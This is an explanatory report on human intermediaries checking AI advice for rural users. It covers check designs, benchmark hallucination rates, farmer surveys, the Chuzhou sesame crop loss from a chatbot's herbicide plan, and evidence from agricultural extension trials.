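# Human intermediaries for checking AI advice in rural and underserved communities

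## What intermediaries do and what checking AI advice involves

An intermediary is a person or organization that connects a source of expert knowledge with the people who use it. Farming, health care and law all have intermediaries, and in rural and underserved areas they may be the closest thing to an expert that people meet. AI chatbots now answer many questions that people used to ask these workers or had nobody to ask. The answers are often good but sometimes wrong, and users with no expert nearby have little way to tell which. One proposed remedy is to have the AI system supply general knowledge and change the local intermediary's job to checking it and adapting it to local conditions.

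A smallholder is a farmer who works a small plot, commonly under two hectares. For example, a woman who grows maize on half a hectare might find ragged holes in the leaves three weeks after planting and want to know what to spray.

If she has no adviser, she asks a neighbour or the shopkeeper, who profits from selling pesticides. She may buy whatever pesticide worked last year on a different insect, or she may wait. These choices sometimes turn out well enough.

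If a farmer can reach a human adviser, he comes to the field, opens the rolled leaves at the centre of a maize plant and finds a caterpillar with a pale upside-down Y on its head. The mark suggests fall armyworm, a moth whose larvae feed on maize. He asks whether she owns a sprayer, names a product the nearest shop stocks, and shows her how to aim the spray into the funnel of leaves where the caterpillars hide. But his training may be fifteen years old, and he may arrive a week late, when the caterpillars are larger and harder to kill.

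On the remaining route, she describes the holes by phone, perhaps with a photograph, and an AI system drafts an answer within seconds. The adviser reads the draft at his desk, replaces a pesticide that isn't registered in the country with one that the shop sells, and sends the answer on. This saves him the journey, but he has not seen the plant. Without him, the farmer would have received the draft unchanged, so a human check should lead to better advice or a better harvest than the unchecked draft would.

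### The workers in between

Extension services bring research-based farming advice to farmers and carry farmers' problems back to researchers. Their field workers are called extension officers or extension agents. Most countries have only one officer for every 1,000 to 2,000 farmers, according to the World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?*. A community health worker is a local person with limited medical training who gives basic care and refers patients to a clinic when they need more. Non-lawyer legal helpers assist people with problems such as debt, eviction or a refused benefit. Some are community justice workers, who are trained to give limited legal help under a legal aid organisation.

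These workers differ in what the law allows them to do, but they usually know less about the subject than the specialist and more than the client. They also know the client's circumstances better than the specialist does, and any case for using them as checkers rests mostly on that advantage.

### Checking, adapting and the ways advice fails

Checking means deciding whether a piece of AI advice is correct and safe for this user. Adapting means changing correct general advice to fit local products, prices and rules, and the user's language and resources. For example, an officer might check a recommended dose and correct a tenfold error, then adapt it by converting the dose per hectare into capfuls for the farmer's own sprayer. The two tasks require different knowledge, so a worker can be good at one and poor at the other. Someone who has never visited the village can verify a dose from a product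 label, but choosing between two effective products may depend on knowing which one the local shop has in stock.

Advice can fail because it contains a false statement. It might describe a herbicide as harmless to a crop that it kills, give an adult's dose for a child's medicine, or state an appeal deadline that no law sets. TechRadar's *Farmer ends up killing 25 acres of his crops after trusting AI* reports that a Chinese farmer lost his sesame seedlings after receiving incorrect herbicide advice. Such statements are wrong everywhere, so anyone with the right reference book can refute them from any distance.

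Advice can also be accurate in general but wrong for the place, as when it recommends an effective pesticide that the farmer's country has not registered, or gives a notice period from another state's tenancy law. Kheistver (2026) makes this complaint in an opinion piece, *Why general-purpose AI falls short in agriculture*: "GenAI knows farming. It doesn't know your field." How often this happens should depend in part on how developers build the system. Chigozie-Okwum, Jauhar and Jones-Garcia (2026), in *Two forms of critical AI literacy and why they matter*, contrast an existing chatbot added to a farm-advice app with a custom one built from local soil data, climate patterns and indigenous knowledge. The existing chatbot is cheaper and quicker to deploy, but it leaves more of the adapting to the intermediary or the farmer.

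Advice can also be sound but impossible for the user to afford or carry out. The recommended spray may cost more than the maize will sell for, the hospital may be a day's travel away, or the court form may require a printer and a fee. *Asking the right questions* (Jones-Garcia, Davis and Singaraju, 2025) traces this risk to a common assumption about new technology, that farmers lack knowledge and that outsiders can fill the gap with the right content. That assumption ignores the social, economic and technical circumstances in which a farmer has to act. Checking the text alone will not reveal this problem, so someone has to know the user's circumstances or ask about them.

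### Four places for a human check

Services that combine AI with human judgement involve the human at different stages, and the stage largely determines which failures the human can catch.

In source vetting, experts approve the documents an AI system draws on, but not each answer. This is usually paired with retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the collection for the passages closest in meaning to the question and gives them, with the question, to a language model that writes the reply. A good local collection makes an answer much less likely to include an unregistered pesticide, but errors are still possible. The collection may have nothing on the pest in question, the search may return a passage about a different one, or the model may misstate a correct passage or fill a gap from its general training. In a spoken service, a mistake in transcribing or translating the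 question can also make the search retrieve the wrong passages.

Approval before delivery means that a person reviews each AI answer before the user receives it, as the adviser did with the maize draft. In a second opinion, the worker decides first, then sees AI comments and may revise the decision. A community health worker, for example, would examine the child and write down a diagnosis and treatment before reading the AI's comments. The comments may reveal a mistake by the worker, who may also spot mistakes in the comments. With referral, the AI answers users directly but passes hard or risky questions to a person, so most users never deal with a human.

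| Arrangement | False statement | True, but wrong for the place | Sound, but out of the user's reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source vetting | Before any question arrives, by keeping false documents out; misses a good document that the model garbles | Before any question arrives, if the documents are local and up to date | Rarely; the experts never meet the user |
| Approval before delivery | Once the draft exists, if the reviewer knows the facts or looks them up | Once the draft exists, if the reviewer knows local products and rules | Only if the question reveals the user's means or the reviewer knows the user |
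| Second opinion | When the AI comment conflicts with what the worker has found | When the worker compares the comment with local stock and rules | During the visit, by asking |
| Referral | Only if the system flags the question; otherwise after the user has the answer | Only if the system recognises that location matters | When the user returns and explains the obstacle |

These methods trade coverage against expert time. Source vetting takes expert time once per document, however many questions follow, while approval takes it for every question. Referral takes little expert time because the system hands over few questions, but this also makes it depend heavily on the system picking the right ones. If a model guesses confidently when it lacks the answer, the system has little basis for referring the question.

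### How often models guess

Models still differ widely on this point. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual recall whose subjects include health and law, though it has no separate category for agriculture. One of its measures, the "hallucination rate", captures how often a model answers wrongly when it should have declined or admitted ignorance. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the formula:

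hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted)

The rate is calculated only from the questions a model did not answer correctly. A rate of 50% means that the model gave wrong answers to half of those questions, not that half of all its answers were wrong.

In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, the two lowest of any model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were both at 50%. OpenAI's next models came three weeks later, and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. The rate rose from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra and from Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon, so a newer model does not necessarily guess less.

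Scores on the test have nonetheless improved over the longer run. When it first appeared, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led 40 models with a net score of 13 on a scale from −100 to 100 and a hallucination rate of 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Carbon now scores 54, even though Artificial Analysis (2026) has since made the test harder by removing questions that had become too easy.

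The share of delivered answers that are wrong is more useful to a checker, and it can be roughly calculated from the published scores. Out of 100 test questions, Opus 5.5 gets about 65 right and 17 wrong and leaves most of the rest unanswered. Argon gets about 48 right and 2 wrong. Someone reviewing the answers to these questions would find an error in roughly one in five from Opus 5.5 and one in 25 from Argon, though Argon's users would go without an answer far more often. Neither figure predicts how the models would do on the maize question, because the test uses difficult questions and measures what a model can recall, while a farm service may give the model the relevant passage. The gap between models still matters to anyone designing a check, because a model that declines to answer instead of guessing has in effect marked the question for referral.

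### What a checker needs

The central difficulty in checking AI advice is that checkers help only if they know or can observe something that isn't available to the AI system, and have time to use it.

Let *e* be the share of AI answers that are wrong, *d* the share of those wrong answers that the checker catches and puts right, and *r* the share of correct answers that the checker mistakenly spoils. Without a check, the user receives wrong advice at rate *e*. With one, the rate is *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*r*. The check therefore reduces errors only when

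*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *r*

Suppose one answer in five is wrong and the checker catches half of the errors. Checking then reduces the total number of errors as long as the checker makes fewer than one in eight correct answers wrong. If only one answer in 25 is wrong and the checker still catches half of the errors, the limit falls to about one in fifty. So a worker who reduces errors when checking a weak system can add errors when checking a strong one, even if the worker's skill stays the same. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, but catching one lethal dose may justify many needless corrections to planting dates.

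False acceptance occurs when a checker approves or follows wrong advice. Fluent prose makes this more likely, since a wrong dose reads as smoothly as a right one. There is little reason to expect *d* to be high if the checker has only the text on the screen and less general training than the model. It should rise when the checker can turn over a leaf, take a child's temperature, read the eviction notice, or open the official pesticide register. It may also help to know how the tool works. Chigozie-Okwum and colleagues argue that extension officers, like farmers, need a basic understanding of what AI apps can and cannot do if they are to take part in designing them. A reviewer with that understanding would know what to check first, such as whether an answer rests on a local document or on the model's general training.

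These checks take minutes per answer. If an officer serves 1,500 farmers and each sends one question a month, the officer must review 75 answers on each of twenty working days. At five minutes per answer, that takes six and a quarter hours a day. The World Bank credits tools that blend AI with human advice with lowering the cost of extension from around $5 per farmer a year to under $1, though it also puts the current cost of delivery at about $1.50. Either amount would pay for very little of an officer's time. At thirty seconds per answer, the officer would finish the day's reviews in under forty minutes, but that is hardly enough time to find a product in a pesticide register, and an officer working at that pace will tend to approve whatever reads well.

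## Farmers' use of AI advice and the sesame loss in Anhui

A farmer who asks a chatbot directly usually gets the answer with no officer in between. It is uncertain how many farmers do this, because recent surveys differ in their questions and in the groups they cover. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) tracks American workers through a nationally representative online survey. McKinsey's *Global Farmer Insights* covers farmers around the world. The marketing firm MorganMyers surveyed American farmers and ranchers, and Valley News Today reported the results in *Survey shows farmers split on AI use in the fields*. *A phone in every pocket, a farming app in almost none?* (Boukaka, Geoffrey and colleagues) examines the apps used by potato-growing households in Kenya. The first three surveys concern generative AI, which is software such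 as ChatGPT that produces text or images on request, while the Kenyan one covers farming apps of every kind.

| Survey | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bick and colleagues, April 2026 | US workers aged 18–64 in agriculture, forestry, fishing and hunting | "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" | 34.8% said yes |
| McKinsey, April–July 2026 | 5,500 farmers worldwide | Use of generative AI for farm-related tasks | 17% use it; 4% pay for it |
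| MorganMyers, 2026, in Valley News Today | 166 US farmers and ranchers | How often they use tools like ChatGPT or Gemini for the farm | 48% weekly or more often |
| Boukaka and colleagues | Over 1,500 households in two Kenyan counties | Apps used for farming | Under 5% use an agriculture-specific app |

None of these figures measures how many farmers act on AI advice about their crops. The question to American workers covers a farm's bookkeeper drafting invoices as well as a grower asking about blight. It also excludes everyone over 64, in an occupation where the average age is 58, according to CropLife's *AI Use in Agriculture Is Broad, But So Is Skepticism*. The share has ranged from 27% to 38% since July 2024 and was highest in the first quarter of that period, so it has not grown steadily.

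The MorganMyers survey comes closest to measuring farmers' use of AI for advice. In it, 40% of farmers said they use AI for crop planning or planting decisions, while 49% said they mainly use it for personal research and drafting. MorganMyers asked separately about AI features built into farm-management platforms, which 39% use daily or weekly. The sample was only 166 people, so even if MorganMyers had drawn them at random, the 48% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. Published accounts of the survey also disagree. MorganMyers' own summary in CropLife says that 75% have ever used such tools and that nearly half of "that group" uses them weekly, which would be about 36% of all respondents.

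More farmers use AI tools than trust them. Only 24% of the MorganMyers respondents said they fully or somewhat trust AI recommendations for their business. If 48% use the tools weekly, at least half of those weekly users do not trust what they read. Some presumably check it, and others may keep to questions where a mistake would do little harm. McKinsey found that 6% of farmers named generative AI or AI search as a trusted source for decisions, while 56% named agronomists as a top influence. In interviews, farmers said they rely on experts who know their circumstances to check product information they have found online.

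About seven in ten of the Kenyan potato households own a smartphone, and seven in ten say they use apps for farming. These are mostly the mobile-money service M-PESA, which they use to get paid, and the messaging app WhatsApp, which they use to talk to buyers. About four households in a hundred use a weather app, and only one or two in a hundred use an app for extension advice. Farmers who use no agricultural app mostly don't know that such apps exist or don't feel able to use them. The survey may miss some AI use, because a household that asks a general chatbot for advice could fall outside these categories.

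The same researchers surveyed 140 Farmer Service Centres, local businesses that collect produce, sell inputs such as seed and pass on advice. Between 20% and 30% of them use agricultural apps. An ongoing trial is training the centres in digital skills to test whether this also benefits farmers. If it does, many Kenyan farmers may get their digital advice through a neighbour who reads it on a screen and could also check it.

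### Public services under way

The available figures for India and China mostly come from the organisations that build or fund the services, and they are counts of downloads or database entries. India's national programme for digital farm advice is called VISTAAR, and the western state of Maharashtra runs a chatbot called MahaVISTAAR. The World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026) describes how the chatbot works. A farmer speaks or types a question in a local language. The system translates it if necessary, searches trusted sources such as research institutes and India's Department of Agriculture, and returns a short answer for the farmer's village or district, along with its source. Showing the source is a useful addition to vetting it, because an extension officer can open it and compare it with the answer.

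People downloaded MahaVISTAAR more than 3 million times in a few months, but some of them were frontline staff, and downloads don't show whether anyone came back with a second question. The southern state of Kerala is building KATHIR, a platform that will suggest diseases and treatments from photographs of damaged crops. It already holds government data on more than 3 million farmers, but a farmer can be in the database without ever having asked for advice.

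Beijing's plant-protection service also relies on a specialised collection. *The Development and Application of Beijing's Smart Crop Protection System* (2025), a presentation hosted by the International Plant Protection Convention (IPPC), lists 50,000 pest-control entries and 400,000 labelled images among its contents. The advertised response rate of above 99% appears to count every question that received an answer, right or wrong.

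In Nigeria, the company Crop2Cash opened an AI telephone hotline for farmers in July 2024. The hotline gives advice in Yoruba, Hausa or English, and the company has since added two more languages, according to GSMA's *Cultivating Climate Resilience for Farmers through Digital Technology* (2025). In Lesotho, a minister said on 20 October 2026 that the government is developing a chatbot for farmers, according to the Government of Lesotho's *Through New Artificial intelligence (AI)-Powered Chatbots Developed by Lesotho Government*, but the chatbot has no users yet.

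These projects respond to a shortage of advisers. *An Agronomist in Every Pocket* (Pethe, 2026) reports one public extension agent for about every 1,150 farmers in India and about every 5,000 in Kenya. GSMA's *Ensuring food security by solving the agricultural information gap* reports one for every 10,000 in Nigeria. If each farmer asked one question a month, a Nigerian officer who reviewed the AI answers would have to check 500 every working day.

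*Selling more rather than growing more* (IFPRI, 2026) reports a study that found farmers value digital advice for helping them sell more rather than grow more. This affects who should check the advice, because an extension officer trained in pests and soils can correct a spray recommendation but may be no better than the chatbot at predicting next week's onion price. A trader who does know the price has a stake in the answer.

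There is even less data on rural use of AI for health and legal advice. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February, and a quarter or less said they use chatbots for medical advice. Rural use could be higher than this national figure because people who live far from a clinic have more reason to ask, or lower because rural populations are older and have poorer connections. There is no comparable rural figure for legal questions, so the scale of unchecked AI legal advice in the countryside is largely guesswork.

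### The sesame field in Chuzhou

The best-known loss from AI farming advice happened in July 2026 in Chuzhou, a city in Anhui province, eastern China. News reports identify the 67-year-old farmer only by his surname, Wu. He learned about the AI software in 2025 and was sceptical at first, according to The Star's *AI pest control advice destroys farmer's entire sesame crop*. Asia Business Daily's *Sesame Died Before the Weeds* reports that over about a year he asked the app when to sow, when to spray and how to use fertiliser. The answers seemed plausible and helped on the farm, and he eventually followed them without checking anywhere else.

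On 10 July Wu asked the app how to remove weeds from his rice paddy. He then asked how to get rid of weeds and insects in his sesame at the same time, and said he wanted to spray with an agricultural drone. The app produced a "100-mu Sesame Aerial Integrated Weed and Pest Control Plan". It included two herbicides, haloxyfop-P and fomesafen, and two insecticides, thiamethoxam and an emamectin-based product. Wu mixed the chemicals and sprayed the whole field. By the next day the sesame was dying faster than the weeds.

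A mu is a Chinese unit of land equal to one-fifteenth of a hectare. Wu's field covered about 150 mu, or 10 hectares (25 acres). Some reports wrongly give the area as 150 acres, six times the actual size, including the OECD's *AI-Generated Pesticide Advice Destroys 150 Acres of Sesame in Anhui*, an AI-generated database entry. Chinese media put the loss at around 150,000 yuan (a little over US$20,000), or about 1,000 yuan per mu.

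Agricultural technicians who inspected the field blamed fomesafen. Haloxyfop-P kills grasses and spares most broad-leaved plants, so it is a reasonable choice for sesame. Fomesafen kills broad-leaved weeds, and sesame is also broad-leaved, as TechRadar points out. Local pesticide dealers and agricultural experts told reporters that spraying fomesafen over an entire sesame field can severely damage the crop, and that its use depends on the crop and the spraying conditions. A worker with a hand sprayer can sometimes aim between the rows, but a drone sprays crop and weeds alike. The plan followed Wu's request for a single pass by drone, which removed any margin of safety that careful spraying might have offered.

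English-language reports disagree even on which chemical did the damage. Asia Business Daily, The Star and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1654* name fomesafen, which fits the explanation about broad-leaved plants. Strip-Till Farmer's *AI Advice Kills 25 Acres of Farmer's Crop* names flufenacet, a different herbicide, and TechRadar has "flusulfasulfaether", which looks like a word-for-word translation of the Chinese name for fomesafen. Similar naming errors in a translated service could defeat a human check, because an officer who types a garbled name into a pesticide register will find nothing or the wrong product.

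### The company's response and its liability

A customer service representative told reporters that the company's AI had no knowledge base of its own and relied on public information from the internet. The Star reports that the company would look further into where the information came from. Neither The Star nor Asia Business Daily mentions compensation or a lawsuit, so it is unclear whether the developer owes Wu anything.

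The developer can point to a notice at the top of the chat window that AI-generated content may contain errors and should be verified. Wu said he had never paid close attention to it. He also chose to mix four chemicals and spray 10 hectares without asking anyone else. But the app gave him a titled plan for his own crop and spraying method, which invites more reliance than a general remark about herbicides would. Wu said he would not have followed the plan if the app had warned him clearly about the risk. He has a point, because the notice appeared above every answer he received in a year, including the useful ones, and so gave him no reason to doubt this answer more than the others.

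When Wu later asked the app what had gone wrong, it replied that fomesafen might have been the cause. The system could evidently connect fomesafen with damage to sesame, but Wu's description of a dead crop was a strong hint. It might have made the connection without that hint on 10 July if he had opened a new conversation and asked whether each product was safe on sesame. Asking the same model a second question before spraying is worthwhile, though it may repeat its mistake.

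Nobody has publicly confirmed which product Wu used or which model it ran on, according to the AI Incident Database. The news accounts do not give the doses or make clear whether the app found the plan through a web search or composed it from its training, or whether the plan included any cautions. The plan's title refers to 100 mu and the field was about 150 mu, so Wu may have scaled up the quantities himself. Much of the coverage goes back to Litchi News, the Chinese outlet that Wu approached for help, so the number of articles adds little to the evidence.

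### Where a check could have stopped the loss

Approval before delivery had the best chance of preventing the loss. The crop, the chemicals and the spraying method were all in the text, so a plant-protection technician could have rejected the plan from another province, without local knowledge. A reviewer without training in herbicides would have had to look up each of the four products, which takes longer than the thirty seconds a busy officer might have. But a day's wait would have done Wu very little harm.

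Vetting the model's sources might have prevented the error. An approved collection that lists the crops on which each herbicide is safe would have given the model a reason not to recommend fomesafen, but only if the search retrieved that restriction. A question about weeds in sesame could just as easily retrieve a passage on which weeds fomesafen controls, and the model might then recommend it based on an accurate document.

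For a second opinion, Wu would have needed a technician who chose a weed treatment before looking at the AI plan. The technician would probably have chosen a different herbicide from the one in the plan, which would have been a reason to look up fomesafen. Wu looked at the plan first and had no proposal of his own to compare with it.

Referral would have depended on the app recognising a risky question. A fixed rule would be safer than the model's judgement. It would send any plan to spray a herbicide mixture over a whole field to a person first. Farmers presumably ask for such mixtures far less often than they ask about sowing dates or rain, so paying people to review these plans might also be affordable.

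Two cheaper checks were available in Chuzhou, a pesticide dealer and a test strip. The dealers who explained the damage afterwards clearly knew enough to prevent it, but the reports don't say where Wu bought the chemicals or whether the seller asked what they were for. Dealers profit from sales, but they have little to gain from killing a customer's crop. As for a test strip, the damage showed within a day, so spraying one mu on 10 July would have revealed the problem by the 11th and cost Wu about 1,000 yuan of sesame.

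### How good answers weaken the habit of checking

Wu was sceptical at first, but a year of useful answers changed his mind. That was a reasonable way to learn, up to a point. A statistical rule of thumb is that after *n* trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. If Wu asked three questions a week and found no fault in about 150 answers, that limit would be 2%, which sounds low enough for a good adviser.

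Whether to check depends on the stakes as well as the error rate. Let *p* be the chance that a plan will ruin the crop, *L* the loss if it does, and *c* the cost of a check that would catch the error. Checking pays when

*p* × *L* > *c*

If a call to a technician costs Wu 50 yuan in time and phone charges, and 150,000 yuan is at risk, the call is worth making when the chance of ruin is above one in 3,000. To be 95% confident that the chance was lower than that, he would have needed 9,000 faultless answers, or sixty years of questions at his rate. For a question about sowing date, where a poor answer might cost 500 yuan, the same call is worth making only if the chance of error is above one in ten. His record with the app could justify skipping the call about sowing date, but it fell far short of justifying that when 150,000 yuan was at risk.

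The app's record was also weaker than it looked, because many wrong answers go unnoticed. If the app had recommended a fifth too much fertiliser, Wu would have wasted some money and still seen a healthy crop. The earlier questions were also mostly ones where a mistake would do little harm, and good answers about sowing are little evidence that the app can be trusted on herbicide mixtures. The same arithmetic applies to an extension officer who approves AI drafts. After several hundred sound drafts, the officer has good reason to expect another, and the better the model, the longer the run before a bad one arrives. A checker who reads every draft with the same attention will find it hard to keep up. Sorting drafts by possible loss, and looking up every herbicide however reliable the system has been, would focus the checking where a mistake would do the most damage.

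### Tests of chatbots on pesticide questions

The Chuzhou case shows that in July 2026 a consumer app could recommend a herbicide that kills the user's crop, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Nobody knows how many farmers sprayed according to plans from the same app that season or how many of their crops were unharmed, and newspapers have little reason to report on a sesame field that did well. Estimating the error rate requires testing such apps on many questions with known answers.

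Early tests of AI farming advice went badly. UC ANR's *Be Wary of Relying on Chat GPT for Agricultural Questions*, from the University of California's extension service, cites a 2023 study by Tzachor and colleagues that found vague and inaccurate answers to African farmers' questions, some serious enough to risk crop losses. In an informal test in June 2024, the article's author asked ChatGPT which insecticides are registered against armyworms in California's water-seeded rice. ChatGPT listed six, but California rice growers used only one of them. The others were not used in the state, not used for armyworms, or no longer on sale.

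The author also asked how to control weedy rice, and ChatGPT suggested herbicides containing penoxsulam or propanil. Weedy rice belongs to the same species as the crop, so a herbicide that rice tolerates will generally not kill the weed either. The mistake resembles the one in Chuzhou, where the plan included a herbicide without accounting for how closely the crop resembled the weeds. Both tests used models from 2023 and 2024, so they provide little evidence of how often a current model would make such an error.

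Newer work tests AI on a whole season of decisions rather than single questions. For the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Can AI Improve Farm Decision-Making?* (2026), researchers entered ChatGPT-4o in the university's farm management competition, where it made decisions alongside experienced producers. They concluded that AI is "not yet a standalone solution" and should complement human expertise. The competition is closer to real farming than a quiz because choices about irrigation, fertiliser and crop protection affect one another. However, it did not test pesticide advice, and GPT-4o was already several generations old when the results came out. More useful recent figures on pesticides come from Ghana, where researchers compared AI answers with the national pesticide rules.

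## What agricultural extension has achieved

An agricultural technician could have corrected the herbicide advice that Wu followed. Governments have employed people to advise farmers for more than a century, so agricultural extension is the longest-running test of whether an intermediary helps. But extension workers have mostly delivered researchers' advice, so their record is better evidence on delivering and adapting advice than on catching mistakes in it.

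### County agents in the United States

The United States built its Cooperative Extension System on its existing land-grant universities, which the federal government began endowing with public land in 1862. The universities taught agriculture, and their research stations ran field trials. The Smith-Lever Act of 1914 added agents to take the results to farmers. Pethe counts more than 100 land-grant universities in the network, with county agents and research stations near most of the country's 3,000 counties.

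Extension agents also pass farmers' questions back to researchers. A county agent who can't identify a disease can send a leaf to a university specialist, and if many farmers report the same problem, a research station can test treatments on local soil. The agent can then check other advice against the results. This kind of local knowledge was available to the University of California author who found that rice growers used only one of the six insecticides ChatGPT named.

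Federal, state and county governments share the cost of extension. The federal government divides its Smith-Lever money among the states mainly by rural and farm population, and the states have to match it. A cut at any of the three levels can therefore leave a county without an agent.

American farmers also have private crop advisers, federal crop insurance, soil surveys, weather stations and a credit system designed for farming, so it is hard to say how much of their productivity they owe to county agents. A poorer country that hires agents but lacks these other supports may not get the same results.

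### Training and Visit

From the 1970s the World Bank promoted a more tightly scheduled model, Training and Visit, in developing countries. Every few weeks, specialists trained village agents in a handful of timely messages. The agents then visited farmers on fixed days, concentrating on "contact farmers", who were meant to pass the advice on to their neighbours. Ethiopia adopted the system in the mid-1980s and by the mid-1990s had moved to one with more local demonstration plots, according to *Accelerating Technical Change through Video-Mediated Agricultural Extension* (Abate, Bernard and colleagues, 2019).

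A fixed timetable made it easier to see whether an agent had turned up, but it required a large permanent staff. A World Bank loan could start such a service, but the government had to keep paying the salaries after the loan ended. Davis, Jones-Garcia and Singaraju write in *Grounding AI in practice* that when extension budgets are tight, salaries take most of the money and little remains for field visits or further training. An agent who has no fuel for his motorcycle can't reach the farmers, though the government still pays his salary.

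Cole and Fernando (2020) add in *‘Mobile’izing Agricultural Advice* that farmers live far apart, often beside their fields and away from good roads, and that supervisors can't easily observe what an agent does in a distant village. They also note that the model relied on farmers believing what a contact farmer told them, which they don't always do.

### Farmer field schools

Field schools try to teach judgement instead of delivering messages. A group of farmers typically meets on a shared plot through the season, counts the pests and the insects that eat them, and decides whether spraying is worthwhile. In principle, this helps them check anyone's advice, including a chatbot's, against what they see in the field.

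Waddington, Snilstveit and colleagues report in *Farmer Field Schools for Improving Farming Practices and Farmer Outcomes* (2014) that field schools had reached 10 to 15 million farmers in 90 countries by that year. Their systematic review found 92 evaluations that compared participants with other farmers, but they judged only 15 sound enough to guide policy. None of the 92 had assigned farmers to field schools at random.

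In the sounder studies, participants' yields were 13% higher than those of comparison farmers, with a 95% confidence interval from 4% to 22%. Profits were 19% higher, but that figure comes from only two studies. In two others, where the programme also helped farmers get inputs or sell their crops, participants earned about two and a half times as much as comparison farmers. An analysis of eight studies found that participants used 23% less pesticide, but an analysis of nine found a 17% reduction, and that estimate was also consistent with no reduction.

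These gains come mainly from pilot projects soon after the training. Waddington and colleagues found no evidence of better harvests in the few national programmes that researchers followed for more than two years. Neighbours who hadn't attended the training did not benefit either. Farmers can copy a neighbour's new seed by watching, but deciding when not to spray takes practice. Large programmes also struggled to find good facilitators, and many recruited extension staff who were used to lecturing.

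A skilled intermediary can therefore improve harvests in a pilot even if the programme doesn't work nationally. The same could happen to services that use extension officers to check AI advice, if the pilot employs the best officers and the national service employs whoever is available.

### Trials of video, phone and text-message advice

In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random which farmers receive the service, so keen or wealthy farmers should be equally common in the groups with and without it. Researchers have run several large trials of digital advice that did not use AI.

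In Ethiopia, extension agents showed groups of farmers short videos on planting in rows, sowing the recommended amount of seed and applying urea fertiliser. They paused the videos to answer questions. Digital Green, a nonprofit that has since built an AI adviser for farmers, developed the approach with the agriculture ministry. Abate and colleagues randomly assigned 347 village clusters to video or ordinary extension and surveyed 2,422 households after the 2017 main season. *Video-Mediated Agricultural Extension to Increase Technology Adoption Among Farmers in Ethiopia*, a later account by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, adds a second season.

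In eastern Uganda, fieldworkers visited maize growers at home and showed them a video on a tablet about seed, spacing, fertiliser and weeding. In *Information and Communication Technologies to Provide Agricultural Advice to Smallholder Farmers*, Van Campenhout, Spielman and Lecoutere compared 3,703 households that saw this video with 256 that saw an unrelated one. Some households in the first group could also call a phone line with recorded messages, and some of those also received text reminders.

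In Gujarat, India, Cole and Fernando studied 1,200 cotton-growing households over two years. A third received free access to a phone service called Avaaj Otalo, a third received the service plus a yearly in-person session, and a third received neither. Callers recorded a question, and an agronomist recorded a reply. The service also sent a weekly voice message about weather and pests.

The largest trials used text messages. *Digital Information Provision and Behavior Change* (Fabregas, Kremer and colleagues, 2025) combined six experiments with 128,000 farmers in Kenya and Rwanda. The messages recommended agricultural lime, which reduces soil acidity, and in some programmes also fertiliser. The researchers tracked purchases through sales records and discount coupons, so they didn't have to rely on farmers' own reports.

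| Programme | Knowledge | Adoption | Yield | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field schools (Waddington and colleagues) | Up 0.21 standard deviations | Good practices up 0.22 standard deviations | Up 13% | Up 19% |
| Video, Ethiopia (Abate and colleagues; J-PAL) | Up 1–2 points on a test; no gain by the second season | Up 3–10 percentage points | No general gain | Not estimated |
| Video, Uganda (Van Campenhout and colleagues) | Higher test scores | More farmers used several of the practices | Up 10.5%, on less land | About $7 per farm, calculated from yields and prices |
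| Phone advice, India (Cole and Fernando) | Test scores up 3% | Recommended cotton inputs up 0.13 standard deviations | No systematic gain | No systematic gain |
| Text messages, Kenya and Rwanda (Fabregas and colleagues) | Odds of knowing what lime is for up by a factor of 1.53 | Up 2 percentage points | Not measured | Calculated from other trials |

A gain of 0.21 standard deviations would move a farmer from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile, a small step. The Indian adoption result is also uncertain. Cole and Fernando tested many outcomes, some of which would look significant by chance, and this one is no longer significant at the usual threshold after they correct for that.

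### Better practice without a better harvest

Advice generally changed farmers' practices more reliably than their yields. In Ethiopia, this may be partly because some official recommendations did little for the crop, even though agents delivered them well. Abate and colleagues point to an earlier trial in which planting teff, the local staple grain, in rows with less seed did not significantly raise yields. A trial of the government's wheat package found a 14% gain by some measures but no significant gain in the yields that farmers reported. An officer who approves an AI answer because it agrees with the ministry's handbook could likewise pass on advice that does little for the crop.

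In Uganda, farmers who saw the video got about a tenth more maize per acre but also planted about a tenth less maize, so their total harvest did not change. Van Campenhout and colleagues value the gain at $6.40 an acre after costs, or $6.90 for the average farm of 1.08 acres. That calculation assumes the farmers had extra maize to sell. If they instead harvested the same amount from less land, their benefit depended on how they used the spare land, and could be worth more or less than $6.90.

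Yield effects are also hard to measure. Ethiopian farmers' own estimates of their plots and harvests showed no significant effect on yield. When Abate and colleagues measured a sample of the plots with GPS, teff yields were 15–20% higher in the video group, but wheat and maize yields were not. Rain also varies so much between farms and years that a trial can easily miss a real gain of a few per cent. So the lack of a clear yield effect in Gujarat doesn't show that the advice was useless.

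### What a person added to the message

The Kenyan text-message programmes included a direct test of human contact. Some farmers received only texts about lime, while others also received a call from a field officer, who repeated the content and answered questions. The call made more farmers aware of lime, but Fabregas and colleagues found no significant difference in how many followed the advice.

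In Gujarat, the yearly in-person session modestly increased use of the phone service. Households that attended it spent 7.3 hours on the service over two years, compared with 6.2 hours for those with only the phone service. Almost 90% of all households with access called at least once, and 40% asked a question.

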